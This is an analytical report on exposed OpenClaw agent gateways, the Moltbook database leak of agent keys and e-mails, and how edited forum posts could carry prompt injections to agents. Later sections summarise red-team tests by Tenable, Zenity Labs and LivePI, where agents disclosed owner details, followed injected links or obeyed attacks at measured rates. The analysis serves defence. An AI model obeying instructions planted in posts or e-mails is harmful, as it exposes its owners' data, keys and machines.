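| Same week | SecurityScorecard's later total | Probably the live dashboard | Instances | Over 135,000 |
| Undated | Dayan, in Kasabji | Not stated | Instances | 42,665 |
| 24 March | Etay Maor, in VentureBeat | Censys, search terms not given | Instances | Almost 500,000 |
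| 31 March | CyberDesserts | Censys, product label on four ports | Live instances | 63,070 |
| Undated | fanweixiao | Not stated | "Publicly reachable" instances | 605,904 |

### Why the counts differ

The counts differ partly because the scanners looked for different things. SecurityScorecard first searched for the panel's page title and found 24,034 instances, then for its icon and found 40,214. Because the method changed, new installations may account for little of the increase, which the company describes as watching the exposure grow in real time. An icon match is also weaker evidence, since only 23,505 of the 40,214 (58 percent) showed an active control panel.

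The three title searches agree fairly well, considering that different companies ran them over nine days in which thousands of people were installing the program. Censys's total is probably a little low because its search covered titles containing Clawdbot and Moltbot but not OpenClaw, a name that had appeared the day before.

The count also depends heavily on which ports are searched. Hunt.io found 47.3 percent of its panels on OpenClaw's default port, 18789, and almost all the rest on 80 and 443, the standard ports for websites. When it searched the same database using other page features and only OpenClaw's own ports, it got between about 6,800 and 8,260 results instead of 17,590. Bitsight's daily scans covered only the default port, so they may have missed about half of the panels that were online.

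InstCounts of instances also differ from counts of addresses, because one machine can serve panels on several ports or under several site names. SecurityScorecard's first figures work out to 1.4 instances per address, whereas 135,000 instances on 42,900 addresses would be more than three per address. Owners probably didn't change their habits that much in a few days. More likely, the dashboard had begun to count differently, perhaps treating each port or site name as an instance. The report has other signs of double counting. Its breakdown of 4,574 addresses by hosting company adds up to 7,122.

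Bitsight's total of over 30,000 counts every instance seen over thirteen days, including those that had gone offline by the end. A cumulative total like this can be much higher than a single day's count. Cruz reports that the company's general scan found around 350 instances on 27 January, but almost 1,000 since the start of the month. A cumulative total could also count a rented server twice if it restarted with a new address.

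Some of the exposed "agents" were honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to imitate a vulnerable system and record who attacks it. Modat had found one by 28 January, a machine with 25 open ports. SecurityScorecard writes that its instances "aren't test instances or honeypots", but gives no method for telling them apart. There were probably too few honeypots to affect the count much. Abandoned experiments may affect it more, because a server that somebody rented for an afternoon and never connected to anything counts the same as one with access to a year of e-mail.

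Cyera also says that most of the instances it found "weren't online", although their panels were accessible. It may mean that the page loaded but had no live connection to the gateway. A visitor without a token would see the same thing, so Cyera could be describing panels that were locked rather than offline.

Tunnels, by contrast, can make the count too low. With a service such as Cloudflare Tunnel, the owner's machine makes an outgoing connection to Cloudflare, which passes visitors through it. A scanner that checks numerical addresses reaches Cloudflare's computers and may miss the panel behind them. Censys thought many owners used tunnels but knew of no reliable figure. A tunnel doesn't add a login by itself, so some hidden panels may also have been open to anyone who learned the web address.

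### Did exposure fall by the end of March?

CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53 percent in six weeks, from SecurityScorecard's 135,000 to its own 63,070, as owners patched, closed ports and moved the gateway back to loopback. Some owners surely did, but comparing the two figures is a poor way to measure the fall, because the March search covered only the default port, 18789, and three neighbouring ports. If the default port still held 47 percent of all panels, as it did in Hunt.io's data, the total on 31 March would have been about 133,000, almost no fall at all.

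Censys searched by page title in January and by product label in March, so the near tripling between its two counts doesn't reliably show that exposure rose rather than fell. CyberDesserts makes a sounder point when it warns that closing a port removes an instance from the scan without changing what the agent can do or what else is on the machine.

Jeremy Turner, who leads threat research at SecurityScorecard, explains in *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* that the first scan for a flaw usually finds the most machines, and the number falls as people patch. The OpenClaw count rose because so many new users were arriving, so the increase doesn't show that owners were getting more careless.

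### The totals of 220,000 to 600,000

The half-million figure comes from one search by Maor, reported in a VentureBeat interview. He said he had seen about 6,300 instances in the first week and 230,000 a week before the interview. The article doesn't give his search terms. Seven days later, CyberDesserts used the same search engine and found an eighth of the half million. It published its search and counted only machines that had responded since 30 March. Seven in eight panels are unlikely to have disappeared in a week, so Maor's search was probably broader and may have matched things that were not working panels.

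The other large totals are no easier to check. Penligent's *Over 220,000 OpenClaw Instances Exposed to the Internet* is a security vendor's blog post. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* takes its headline figure from the Watchboard, which later showed 605,904. BestHub also says China has the most instances, about 14,000, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 250,000. fanweixiao's later summary lists 345,097 for China, but doesn't explain how the Watchboard finds instances or when it removes them. The Watchboard also advertises a company that sells secure hosting for agents.

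Writers then combined these numbers. VentureBeat listed Bitsight's 30,000 in a table as "exposed instances with security risks", although Cruz had counted every instance Bitsight could see, risky or not. *ASTELD*, an academic paper published in August by Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), reports approximately 500,000 internet-facing instances, more than 30,000 "with material security risks" and more than 15,000 that attackers could exploit directly. These numbers match three unrelated scans, by Maor in March, Bitsight in January and February, and SecurityScorecard in February, though together they look like one survey narrowing down to the worst cases.

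(Cruz has a better example of a bad source. A map that people shared in January as the worldwide distribution of OpenClaw turned out to show terrorist incidents between 1970 and 2015.)

### From exposed to open

Most of the instances that Censys saw on 31 January required a token, but the company gave no percentage. Title and icon searches can't provide one, because they match locked and open panels alike. A researcher has to try connecting to someone else's gateway to tell the two apart, and Cruz writes that Bitsight did not interact with any instance outside its control.

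According to Kasabji, Dayan identified 42,665 exposed instances and "actively verified" 5,194 of them (12 percent) as vulnerable, apparently by testing them. Kasabji doesn't describe the test or say how many instances Dayan tried it on. If he tried only some, the true share could be higher than 12 percent.

Kasabji adds that 93.4 percent had "authentication bypass conditions". The sentence is ambiguous, but the percentage most naturally refers to the 5,194, which would make about 4,850 instances, or 11 percent of the total. Tiamat's *OpenClaw Has 42,000+ Exposed Instances and a CVSS 8.8 RCE* applies it to all 42,000 instead. That would mean nearly 40,000 machines let strangers in, which is hard to reconcile with Censys's finding that most panels required a token.

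O'Reilly's results don't help much in estimating the share of panels that were open. Eight open panels would be 0.4 percent of all 1,800, or 15 percent of the 55 that were either open or had a working login. The second figure is close to Dayan's share, but it leaves out an unknown number of panels that HackingPassion places "somewhere in between". A reasonable guess for early February is about a tenth, which would be a few thousand open machines.

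Some locked panels were poorly protected. Cruz found that OpenClaw let owners set any token, even the single letter "a", which an attacker could guess at once. Owners who opened the panel over an unencrypted connection also saw an error message naming a setting that would remove the error. That setting turned off the approval of new devices and left the token as the only barrier. Nobody seems to have counted how many owners used the setting or how many tokens were guessable.

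### What "vulnerable" meant

SecurityScorecard's first figures included 12,812 instances that attackers could exploit through remote code execution, which lets an outsider run programs on someone else's machine. The company also said 63 percent of deployments were vulnerable. Infosecurity Magazine reports the two numbers in one sentence, but 12,812 is only 32 percent of the 40,214 instances, or 45 percent of the 28,663 addresses. It would be 63 percent of about 20,300, a total that is not among the published figures. Counting every known flaw doesn't seem to explain the higher percentage, because the same article puts instances with known vulnerabilities at just 1,493.

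The revised figure of 35.4 percent does equal 15,200 divided by 42,900, but SecurityScorecard describes the 15,200 as instances and the 42,900 as addresses. If there really were 135,000 instances at the time, 15,200 was 11 percent of them.

The number of instances linked to earlier breaches changed far more, from 549 in the first version to 53,300 in the revised one. Nothing that happened in a day or so could explain a hundredfold rise, so the definition must have changed. SecurityScorecard explains later in the report that an instance counts as linked if the organisation hosting the machine has appeared in breach records. For a server rented from a large cloud company, such a link is almost no evidence that anyone had broken into the agent.

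The report doesn't describe testing the instances for the flaws either. It lists scanning, fingerprints and the company's own breach data as its methods, and infers from old names that owners were running unpatched versions. An old version has the flaw in its code, but an attacker may still be unable to use it. The report names three flaws:

- CVE-2026-25253 needs the owner to click a malicious link, and it works even on a gateway that is not exposed.
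- CVE-2026-25157 is in the Mac app. Hunt.io looked up 2,500 of its addresses and found 98.6 percent of them at hosting companies, which mostly rent out Linux machines.
- CVE-2026-24763 lets commands escape from a Docker sandbox, so an attacker would presumably need a way to give the agent commands first.

The 15,200 instances had serious faults, and their owners needed to update. But none of those faults lets a stranger take over a machine simply by finding its panel, so 15,200 is not an estimate of how many panels were open.

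*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* goes further and calls all of its roughly 17,500 instances vulnerable to CVE-2026-25253. It describes the flaw as a page that gives the stored keys to anyone who requests them, but Kasabji and SecurityScorecard both describe an attack through a link. It also gets the project's history backwards, treating Clawdbot and Moltbot as offshoots of an original OpenClaw. Its count of page titles is probably still sound, since it doesn't depend on these claims.

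### How slowly repairs reached owners

The page titles are better evidence of whether panels had been updated. Version 2026.1.29, the first under the OpenClaw name, came out on 29 or 30 January and fixed all three flaws. A panel still titled Clawdbot or Moltbot was therefore running an older version.

| Name in the page title | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, 3 February | SecurityScorecard, 9 February |
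|---|---|---|
| Clawdbot | 68.9% (about 12,040) | 39.5% (9,280) |
| Moltbot | 22.3% (about 3,900) | 38.5% (9,048) |
| OpenClaw | 8.8% (about 1,540) | 22.0% (5,177) |

About ten days after the January fixes came out, 78 percent of the panels still lacked them. SecurityScorecard flagged only 35.4 percent as open to remote code execution, which is odd because all three flaws were in the older versions. Perhaps the dashboard could detect the exact version on only some machines.

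The Moltbot row is surprising because the program had that name for only three days, yet the number of Moltbot panels more than doubled between the two scans. The companies' methods differ, but Cruz also saw the number rise in Bitsight's daily scans and could not find the cause. Ready-made server images may explain it. SecurityScorecard infers that many owners were reusing the same insecure templates, because instances were clustered at a few hosting companies. A template made in the last days of January would have kept installing Moltbot.

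Cruz worries that these late installations could still run with no authentication, because the option's removal appears in the release notes for the first OpenClaw version. But release notes normally cover everything since the previous release, and the Moltbot copies should already have had the login rules of 26 January. The copies most likely to run without a login were those still named Clawdbot, so 39.5 percent is a rough ceiling for the share of panels that were open on 9 February. The real share was probably well below that, because many owners of Clawdbot copies had set a token.

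### The published critique

*SecurityScorecard STRIKE Report Analysis (Feb 2026)*, the code review that disputed SecurityScorecard's account of the default settings, accepts much of the rest of the report. It agrees that the three flaws were real, that exposed servers with old software were dangerous, and that the advice to owners was sound. It also calls the icon method reliable, and two of the three icon fingerprints matched files in the current code.

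The reviewer mainly objects to what the report omits. The developers had patched all three flaws before it appeared, and the gateway would not start on a public address without a token or password. By default, it also prompted the owner to approve commands. The reviewer tested five other weaknesses listed on SecurityScorecard's dashboard and found none exploitable in version 2026.2.6-3. The reviewer calls the company's statistics "unverifiable".

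The start-up check is a serious omission, because the check is a large part of why a panel could be exposed without being open. The approval prompts matter less, since an intruder who controlled the gateway could probably switch them off.

The larger problem is that the reviewer tested the newest code, which most exposed machines were not running. The reviewer acknowledges this and suggests that SecurityScorecard's description may fit the older versions better. The reviewer is more reliable on what a new user would get in February, while SecurityScorecard is more reliable on the machines then online, at least on their age. Calling the 63 percent figure "unverifiable" is too generous, because anyone could have checked it against the company's own totals.

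The review also lists a flaw that SecurityScorecard left out, CVE-2026-25593, which let a program on the same machine take control of the gateway without logging in. The developers fixed it in version 2026.1.20. Because the gateway at that time treated visitors coming through a reverse proxy as local users, this flaw may have put exposed panels at more risk than the three flaws in SecurityScorecard's report.

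## How did Moltbook's database come to expose every agent's key?

Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a service that hosts databases for websites. As is normal for a Supabase site, Moltbook's website gave every visitor the database's address and a key to it. But Moltbook had not set the rules that limit what visitors can do in the database, so anyone could use that key to read every agent's forum key and almost everything else Moltbook had stored.

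### A public key and the rules behind it

On a traditional website, the visitor's browser sends requests only to the site's server. The server holds the database password, checks what the visitor may see, and sends back a page. A Supabase site can do without much of that server, because code in the visitor's browser sends requests straight to the database through a web interface called the Data API. This saves the developer a lot of work, but the database then has to make the checks that the server would have made.

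The browser sends a publishable key with each request, and this key identifies the site, not the visitor. Snap's *Understanding API keys*, a copy of Supabase's documentation, rates the key's privileges as low and lists web pages and source code among the safe places to put it. Supabase also issues secret keys, which give full access and are meant only for a site's own servers.

Supabase's *Part Two*, an older tutorial, raises the worry that a stranger could read the key in the page's code. Row Level Security addresses this by having the developer write policies for each table, such as "owners may read their own agents' rows", which the database applies to every request. If the visitor has logged in, the request also includes a signed token that identifies them to the database. According to Supabase's *Securing your data*, the publishable key is safe to expose once these policies are on.

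Suppose a small forum stores three agents in one table:

| Agent | Karma | Forum key | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pebble | 12 | secret 1 | Ana |
| Barnacle | 340 | secret 2 | Ben |
| Driftwood | 7 | secret 3 | Chloe |

The forum's only policy is that owners may read their own agents' rows. Someone now requests the name and forum key of every agent:

| Who sends the request | Rules on | Rules off |
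|---|---|---|
| A stranger with the publishable key | No rows | All three rows |
| Ben, logged in, with the publishable key | Barnacle's row | All three rows |
| The forum's own server, with a secret key | All three rows | All three rows |

The stranger uses the same key in both cases, so the visible key was not Moltbook's mistake. Several accounts get this wrong. Okta's *Agents run amok* says that Moltbook "mistakenly included" the key in its page code, and Infosecurity Magazine's *Vibe-Coded Moltbook Exposes User Data, API Keys and More* calls the exposed key a "single point of failure". Moltbook could not hide the key while browsers needed it to fetch data. Leaking a secret key would have been a mistake, because secret keys bypass Row Level Security.

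Moltbook also made the leak worse by storing the forum keys in readable form, in the same records as the agents' names and karma. NHIMG, a training company that specialises in machine credentials, recommends storing only a hash of each key, a scrambled version that can't practically be turned back into the original. The site can still check a key by hashing it and comparing the result with the stored hash. Someone who copied the hashes could not have logged in with them.

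### Two independent discoveries

O'Reilly was already in touch with Schlicht about a different flaw, which he had used to trick xAI's chatbot Grok into signing up for a Moltbook account. O'Reilly told 404 Media that when he offered to help with security, Schlicht answered, "I'm just going to give everything to AI." O'Reilly sent some instructions for the AI and heard nothing more for a day. According to 404 Media's fuller account, he had not yet found the open database, though Tech Newsday makes it sound as if Schlicht left a report about it unanswered for that day.

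After O'Reilly found the exposed database, he spent several hours trying to reach Moltbook's founders over social media before Schlicht replied on X, according to BeyondMachines' *Researcher Reports that AI Social Network Moltbook Leaks All AI Agent Authentication*. Reporters at 404 Media saw the database address in the site's code and the list of forum keys, and used that access to change O'Reilly's Moltbook account with his permission.

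O'Reilly thought Moltbook had either never turned on Row Level Security for its table of agents or never written any policies for it. The first is more likely, because a table with Row Level Security on and no policies normally returns nothing to outsiders. He said Moltbook could have protected the keys with two SQL database commands, one to turn on Row Level Security for the table and another to let users see only their own agents' data.

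Wiz found the same fault by browsing the site as ordinary visitors would. Within minutes, Nagli's team found the publishable key in the JavaScript code that the site sends to browsers. The team then requested a few agents' names and forum keys from the database. The database should have returned an empty list or an error, but it returned the forum keys of the site's most popular agents.

To find the other tables, the researchers requested some that did not exist, and the error messages suggested the names of real ones. They found the rest through GraphQL, another way of querying the database, which can list everything available to query.

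### What the database contained

Wiz describes four tables in some detail:

| Table | Contents | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Forum key, claim token and verification code for each registered agent, with karma and follower counts | About 1.5 million agents |
| Owners | Personal details, including X handles and e-mail addresses | Over 17,000 people |
| Agent messages | Private conversations between agents | 4,060 conversations |
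| Observers | E-mail addresses of people who signed up early for a planned product, "Build Apps for AI Agents" | 29,631 addresses |
| All tables together | | About 4.75 million records |

The claim token is the secret part of an agent's claim link. The forum key was the most valuable of the three secrets because it controls the agent's account.

The leak exposed 1.5 million keys but affected fewer people, because every registered account had a key and one person could register accounts in bulk. The owners table is a better guide to how many people were involved.

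The four tables account for roughly 1.55 million of the 4.75 million records. Most of the other 3.2 million were presumably posts, comments, votes, follows and notifications, some of which anyone could already see on the site. Wiz also lists tables for site administrators, identity checks and developers' apps, but doesn't describe their contents.

Wiz reports that 35,000 e-mail addresses were exposed, but its tables count more than 46,000 owners and early sign-ups combined. Wiz doesn't explain the difference. Most owners probably had no address on file. NHIMG cites a Reuters report that the leak exposed the addresses of "more than 6,000 owners", and adding the 29,631 early sign-ups gives about 35,600. Wiz's sample request to the owners table also selects only records with an e-mail address, which suggests that some had none. Moltbook confirmed ownership through a tweet, so it may not have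 needed an address.

Other reports added to the confusion. Neowin counted the 35,000 as owners only and added the 29,631 sign-ups to them. *Moltbook 'vibe-coded' flaw exposed AI chats & keys* (Salmon, 2026) gives about 30,000 "user" addresses. That is close to the number of early sign-ups, but people who signed up early did not necessarily have an agent on the forum.

### Four repairs in one evening

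Wiz's timeline, in UTC, runs from the evening of 31 January into 1 February:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:48 | Wiz contacts Moltbook by direct message on X |
| 22:06 | Wiz reports that strangers can read the agents table |
| 23:29 | First fix: Moltbook secures the tables of agents, owners and site administrators |
| 00:13 | Second fix: Moltbook secures private messages, notifications, votes and follows |
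| 00:31 | Wiz finds that strangers can still change any post |
| 00:44 | Third fix: Moltbook blocks these changes |
| 00:50 | Wiz finds three more open tables, including the early sign-ups |
| 01:00 | Final fix: Moltbook secures all remaining tables |

The forum keys stayed readable for 83 minutes after Wiz reported the fault, and the private messages stayed readable for another 44 minutes. Wiz traces the fault to "a single Supabase configuration setting", but a developer has to apply that setting to each table. Moltbook first secured the tables with the most obvious secrets, which left the others open.

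Reading and changing data also need separate rules. Moltbook had to let anyone read the posts on its public forum while preventing strangers from editing them. To show that editing was still possible, Wiz replaced the title and text of a live post with a note calling it a disclosure test. Moltbook then blocked editing, so Wiz could not restore the original, and Moltbook's team deleted the post a few hours later.

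Wiz found the last three tables only because it kept looking. At least some of them belonged to the planned developer product, which was easy to overlook when repairing the forum. Moltbook's team does not seem to have worked from a complete list of its tables. Turning off Supabase's Data API would have closed every table to the publishable key at once, but it would also have broken any part of the site that relied on the API.

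It isn't clear whether O'Reilly or Wiz prompted the first fix. BeyondMachines credits O'Reilly's instructions, Wiz credits its own report, and Schlicht was in contact with both. If the rules had been missing since the forum's launch on 27 or 28 January, strangers could have read the forum keys for about four days.

### Did Moltbook replace the forum keys?

Securing the database did not cancel any forum keys that someone had already copied. The usual remedy is to issue new keys and disable the old ones, but according to BeyondMachines, this was difficult for Moltbook because agents identified themselves only by their forum keys, and owners had no web login or password recovery. Cancelling every key at once would have locked out all legitimate users.

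O'Reilly suggested two ways around this. Moltbook could let each agent exchange its old key for a new one during a grace period, or it could e-mail new keys to the owners. During an exchange, a thief with a stolen key could claim the new one before the real agent did. E-mail would have reached only about a third of the owners, if Reuters' figure of roughly 6,000 addresses is right.

Accounts differ on whether Moltbook reset the keys. VKTR's *Moltbook, "the homepage for the agent internet"* says Moltbook went offline for a time and reset all of them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Ning Li, 2026), a study of posting patterns on the forum, says the same and dates the restart to 3 February, after a 44-hour shutdown. Neither Wiz's timeline nor 404 Media's article mentions a reset. NHIMG reviewed the coverage and found no source confirming one.

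Li gives no source for the reset, and the study's dates are inconsistent. It puts the shutdown at about 17:35 UTC on 31 January and the restart nearly 68 hours later, at about 13:25 on 3 February, but Wiz was still editing a live post seven hours after the supposed shutdown. The study also says that some agents resumed posting quickly because they "required no manual reconfiguration", which is hard to reconcile with a reset of every key. Posting data can show that the forum went quiet, but not whether Moltbook changed the keys.

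Moltbook may well have replaced the keys, but there is little public evidence that it did. It has since added a login for owners, which would make a stolen key much easier to replace. A later copy of the joining instructions on skills.cat, a catalogue of agent skills, tells owners to verify an e-mail address first so that they can log in and manage the agent's account.

### How far does AI-written code explain the fault?

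On 30 January, the day before the leak became public, Schlicht posted on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for Moltbook, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. In the version Wiz quotes, he says he had a vision for the technical architecture and AI made it a reality. This is known as vibe coding, where a person describes the software they want, an AI writes it, and often nobody reads the code closely.

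Ami Luttwak, a co-founder of Wiz, called the fault a classic byproduct of vibe coding, because people who code this way work fast and often forget basic security. Others whom Salmon quotes largely agree. Michael Bell, who runs Suzu Labs, said that AI tools "generate functional code, not secure code". Noelle Murata, an engineer at the security company Xcape, compared them to junior developers whose work needs review. Lydia Zhang of Ridge Security Technology said that configuration mistakes are often outside the code itself. A Supabase site can work perfectly with Row Level Security turned off, so a developer who only checks that the pages load will not notice the problem, whether a person or an AI built the site.

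People made this kind of mistake long before AI tools wrote websites. OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common security faults in web applications, has put broken access control first since 2021. In September 2025, DeepStrike (2025), a security-testing company, described getting a platform's full list of active projects through a Supabase interface that lacked proper row rules. Wiz compares the Moltbook leak to a data leak at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company with plenty of professional engineers.

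Studies show that access faults are also common in AI-built sites. *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (2026) catalogued 1,186 vulnerabilities in such software. Broken access control was the largest category (339 vulnerabilities) and affected 64 percent of the applications. That category covers much more than missing Supabase rules, so the percentage doesn't measure how many sites had Moltbook's fault.

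Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) is a closer comparison because every site it covered used Supabase. The 98 percent figure is not very informative, since it includes minor faults such as missing browser-security settings. The scan also lists a visible public key as a serious flaw on 308 sites, although the article elsewhere describes the key as public by design.

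The scan found that strangers could read tables on 39 of the 1,072 sites, or 3.6 percent. But the test needed a site's public key, and the scanner apparently found one on only 308 sites, so the share among those was about 13 percent. Some of the readable tables may have been meant for the public.

Symbiotic Security also reports that strangers could change or delete records on 172 sites, but that number is doubtful. The company says its tests changed no data, so it must have relied on how the databases responded. When Row Level Security hides a record from a visitor, a request to change or delete it can do nothing but return no error, which a scanner could mistake for success. A forbidden attempt to add a record normally produces an error, and the scan found only 14 sites where strangers could add one.

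Even at 13 percent, most of the AI-built sites did not have readable tables, so AI-written code does not make the fault inevitable. It is harder to say whether such code makes the fault more likely, because Symbiotic Security, which sells security tools, did not scan Supabase sites built by people for comparison.

The lack of human review probably mattered more than who or what wrote the code. Schlicht's statement suggests he may not have known how the database was set up, and he planned to pass O'Reilly's earlier warning to an AI as well. An experienced developer could also have forgotten the rules, but one who had created the tables by hand would at least have known which tables existed. O'Reilly supports letting more people build software with AI, provided they learn security as fast as they learn to build.

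An automatic check could have caught the missing rules. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI models build web applications, gives the models Supabase tools, including one that reports missing Row Level Security policies. It is not known whether Schlicht's AI had such a tool in January, or whether anyone asked it to check.

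## What could be done with the forum's leaked data?

Someone who copied the 1.5 million leaked keys could have posted and sent messages as any agent on Moltbook. These keys did not give access to the agents' computers, and nobody could use them to run up charges with Anthropic or OpenAI. The same database created more serious risks because it also exposed owners' e-mail addresses and OpenAI keys in private messages, and it let outsiders rewrite posts that agents would later read.

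### What a forum key controlled

Some coverage made the forum keys sound more powerful than they were. 404 Media's headline refers to taking control of "Any AI Agent on the Site", but the article explains that this means the agent's forum account. In IT Security Guru's *Moltbook* (2026), Ian Porteous of the security company Check Point warned that "millions of API keys might still be at risk" without saying which service the keys were for.

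A thief with an agent's forum key could use another computer to post and vote as the agent and read its private messages. The key didn't connect the thief to the machine where the agent ran, because that machine always starts the exchange with Moltbook. Okta gives the example of someone hijacking a popular agent to promote a cryptocurrency fraud.

O'Reilly told 404 Media that a thief could have used the key of Andrej Karpathy's agent to publish scams or fake opinions on AI safety. Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder, had 1.9 million followers on X. The posts would have appeared on Moltbook, not on his X account, so most of his followers would have seen them only if somebody shared them on X. That was quite likely, because Moltbook posts were going viral on social media that week.

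A thief with a forum key could also influence real agents indirectly. The thief could change which accounts and submolts an agent followed, which would change the posts in its feed. The thief could also write to other agents. According to Tenable's *I pretended to be an AI agent on Moltbook*, Moltbook required a human's approval before a private conversation could start. A thief could presumably still continue a conversation that the owners had already approved, but the messages would have an effect only if the other agent acted on them.

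### The takeover and the edited post

With O'Reilly's permission, 404 Media ran a test on his Moltbook account and showed that outsiders could change an account without its owner's login. The article doesn't say what the reporters changed or whether they used his forum key. The test did not involve O'Reilly's computer.

Wiz edited a live post as a test, using only the publishable key and no forum key. The edit worked even after Moltbook had secured the forum keys and private messages, so replacing every forum key would not have prevented it. Wiz says an outsider could have put prompt injections, among other things, in a post, but its own edit was a harmless notice, and it did not measure how agents reacted.

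### Provider keys in private messages

A thief could use the OpenAI keys in the private messages immediately, from any computer, and OpenAI would bill the account owners for the usage. The thief wouldn't have to trick an agent or get past any safeguards on the agent's machine.

Wiz doesn't say how many such keys it found, so the possible cost is unknown. Moltbook's repair hid the messages but could not disable the OpenAI keys. Each owner had to cancel the key with OpenAI, and an owner whose agent had shared a key without asking might not have known to do so.

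People and agents also exposed keys in public posts and comments, where anyone could read them without the database leak. Zhang, Mei and colleagues searched 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments for *Agents in the Wild* (2026) and found 572 strings that looked like API keys, including one that matched the format of an Anthropic key. The researchers matched patterns and did not test the keys, so some may have been placeholders, expired or made up by a language model.

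### E-mail addresses tied to X accounts

Moltbook already displayed owners' X handles, but it was supposed to keep their e-mail addresses private. The leaked table of owners listed both together, along with names, and the database also showed which agents each person owned. These details are useful for phishing, in which a criminal poses as someone trustworthy to get a person to reveal a password or install something.

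A criminal could use the leaked data to send an agent's owner a fake e-mail from Moltbook. It could greet her by name, mention her X handle and her agent, and ask her to install a security update. She might believe it because the details are correct and, if she has read about the leak, she would expect an update. If she installs it, the criminal may get into her computer, which would not be possible with a forum key.

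A criminal could have made such a personal approach only to owners with an address on file, about 5,400 people by Wiz's totals. Wiz describes the other 29,631 leaked addresses as early sign-ups, with no handles attached. The criminal could still have emailed those people about the developer product they were waiting for.

An e-mail could also target the agent with a prompt injection. If the owner has connected an inbox, the agent may read the message before she does. The Clawdbot manual of 25 January warned that e-mails and web pages can carry hostile instructions even when only the owner can message the agent.

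### From an edited post to an agent's machine

Anyone with a Moltbook account could publish a prompt injection without database access, but few agents were likely to see it. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes how spam in the main submolt pushed an ordinary post out of the 15 newest within a minute. Some of the top-ranked posts, however, had been there for more than 17 days, and Moltbook's instructions had agents fetch the top posts on their regular visits.

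An attacker who could edit posts would therefore have reached a much larger audience, because they could have rewritten a post that agents were already reading, under the name of an author those agents might already know. Zenity Labs made its observations in mid-February or later, after Moltbook had closed the database, but the top posts were probably hard to displace in January too, since one had 315,446 upvotes by the 31st.

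For an edited post to steal something from an agent's machine, five conditions had to hold:

1. The agent reads the post.
2. The model obeys the text as an instruction.
3. The agent has a tool that can do harm, such as access to files or the command line.
4. No approval prompt or container stops the action.
5. The result can leave the machine and reach the attacker.

(An instruction to delete files would cause damage even without the fifth condition.) The following numbers are invented to show how the conditions combine. Each percentage applies only to the agents remaining after the row above.

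| Condition | Invented percentage | Agents left |
|---|---|---|
| Agents using the forum | | 1,000 |
| Reads the post | 50% | 500 |
| Obeys it | 10% | 50 |
| Has a harmful tool | 80% | 40 |
| Nothing stops the action | 50% | 20 |
| The result can leave | 90% | 18 |

The attacker steals something from 18 of the 1,000 agents, or 1.8 percent. Changing one percentage at a time gives very different results:

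| Change to the invented numbers | Agents robbed |
|---|---|
| The result can always leave | 20 |
| 60% of models obey | 108 |
| 1% of models obey | About 2 |
| Safeguards stop 95% of the actions | About 2 |
| Only 1% of agents read the post | Fewer than 1 |

Obedience has the lowest rate of any step in this example, so it has the most room to rise. Raising it from 10 to 60 percent multiplies the damage by six, whereas removing every barrier to data leaving the machine adds only two agents to the total. A defender can work on any step, and would do well to choose one whose rate can be brought close to zero.

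The calculation leaves out the tendency of agents that run the same model to react alike, so one wording might work on hundreds of agents or on almost none. It also leaves out repeat visits. If each visit gave an independent 10 percent chance of obeying, ten visits would raise the chance that an agent obeys at least once to 65 percent, and the attacker would rob about 117 agents. The visits are not independent, because a model that ignored a text once will probably ignore it again, but an attacker who could edit the post could keep changing the wording.

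Porteous describes the danger as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and the ability to act externally. An OpenClaw agent with ordinary permissions that visited Moltbook probably had all three. The harm would then depend mostly on whether the model followed instructions in that content and whether anything stopped it, neither of which the phrase covers.

### How readily did agents obey?

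In February, a researcher at the security company Tenable used a small program built with an AI coding tool to register several accounts on the live forum and pose as an agent. The first post to get replies received three, all spam, and two of them asked the supposed agent to run a command. When the researcher asked for interviews, some agents gave their owners' first names and hobbies, and one mentioned cameras in a chicken coop.

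The researcher then asked agents for simple information about their computers and tried to get them to run a command. This had "minimal success", though it did elicit some information. Tenable doesn't say that any agent ran the command. The agents belonged to strangers, so nobody knows which models they used, what tools they had or whether their owners had set up approvals. Nobody knows how many agents saw the posts either. The poor response may mean that the models were cautious, or that agents missed the posts among the spam.

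Zenity Labs had more success with a milder request. Its researchers first inserted test posts into a saved copy of Moltbook's feed and gave it to their own agents, which ran GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet and Opus models. The agents largely ignored simple prompt injections and sometimes downvoted posts that looked like spam. They responded better to stories, open questions and discussion of how agents are configured.

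The researchers then published posts of the kind that had worked on Moltbook, each with a harmless link to their own website. In less than a week, the link drew over 1,600 visits from more than 1,000 IP addresses in over 70 countries. This is the best evidence that text on the forum could make many agents act outside it.

The visits are weaker evidence that the agents would have done something harmful. Opening a link is a normal part of reading a forum, and a model that does so might still refuse to send someone its owner's keys. Zenity Labs also counts each address as an agent without explaining how it ruled out people and automated link checkers, and its conclusion refers to hundreds of active agents, not a thousand. Since nobody knows how many agents read the posts, nobody can calculate from the visits what share of them obeyed.

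Zhang and colleagues classified 4.9 percent of the replies to attack posts as compliant and 7.5 percent as defensive. These figures are only a rough measure of how often agents obeyed, because an agent can write that it agrees and do nothing, or obey without replying. The classification also relied on keywords, and the models behind the accounts are unknown.

The most controlled figures come from *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026). *LivePI* tested five models on a real OpenClaw installation on a rented server, with test accounts for e-mail and chat and a small cryptocurrency wallet. The models were Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and two Chinese models, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. Each faced 169 attacks, of which between 10.7 and 29.6 percent succeeded, depending on the model.

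Those totals probably overstate the risk from a forum post. Fifteen of the attacks were group chat messages that addressed the agent directly, and these succeeded against every model. Without them, about 3 of 154 attacks succeeded against the most resistant model (2 percent) and about 35 of 154 against the least resistant (23 percent). None of the attacks used Moltbook itself, but most of the remaining ones were in e-mails, documents and a public web page, which are closer to a Moltbook post.

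The models also differ from those of January, when the Clawdbot manual recommended Claude Opus 4.5 for its ability to recognise prompt injections. The manual advised against smaller models such as Claude Haiku for agents with tools, and said that prompt injection "is not solved". An agent whose owner had chosen a cheap model might have been much easier to fool.

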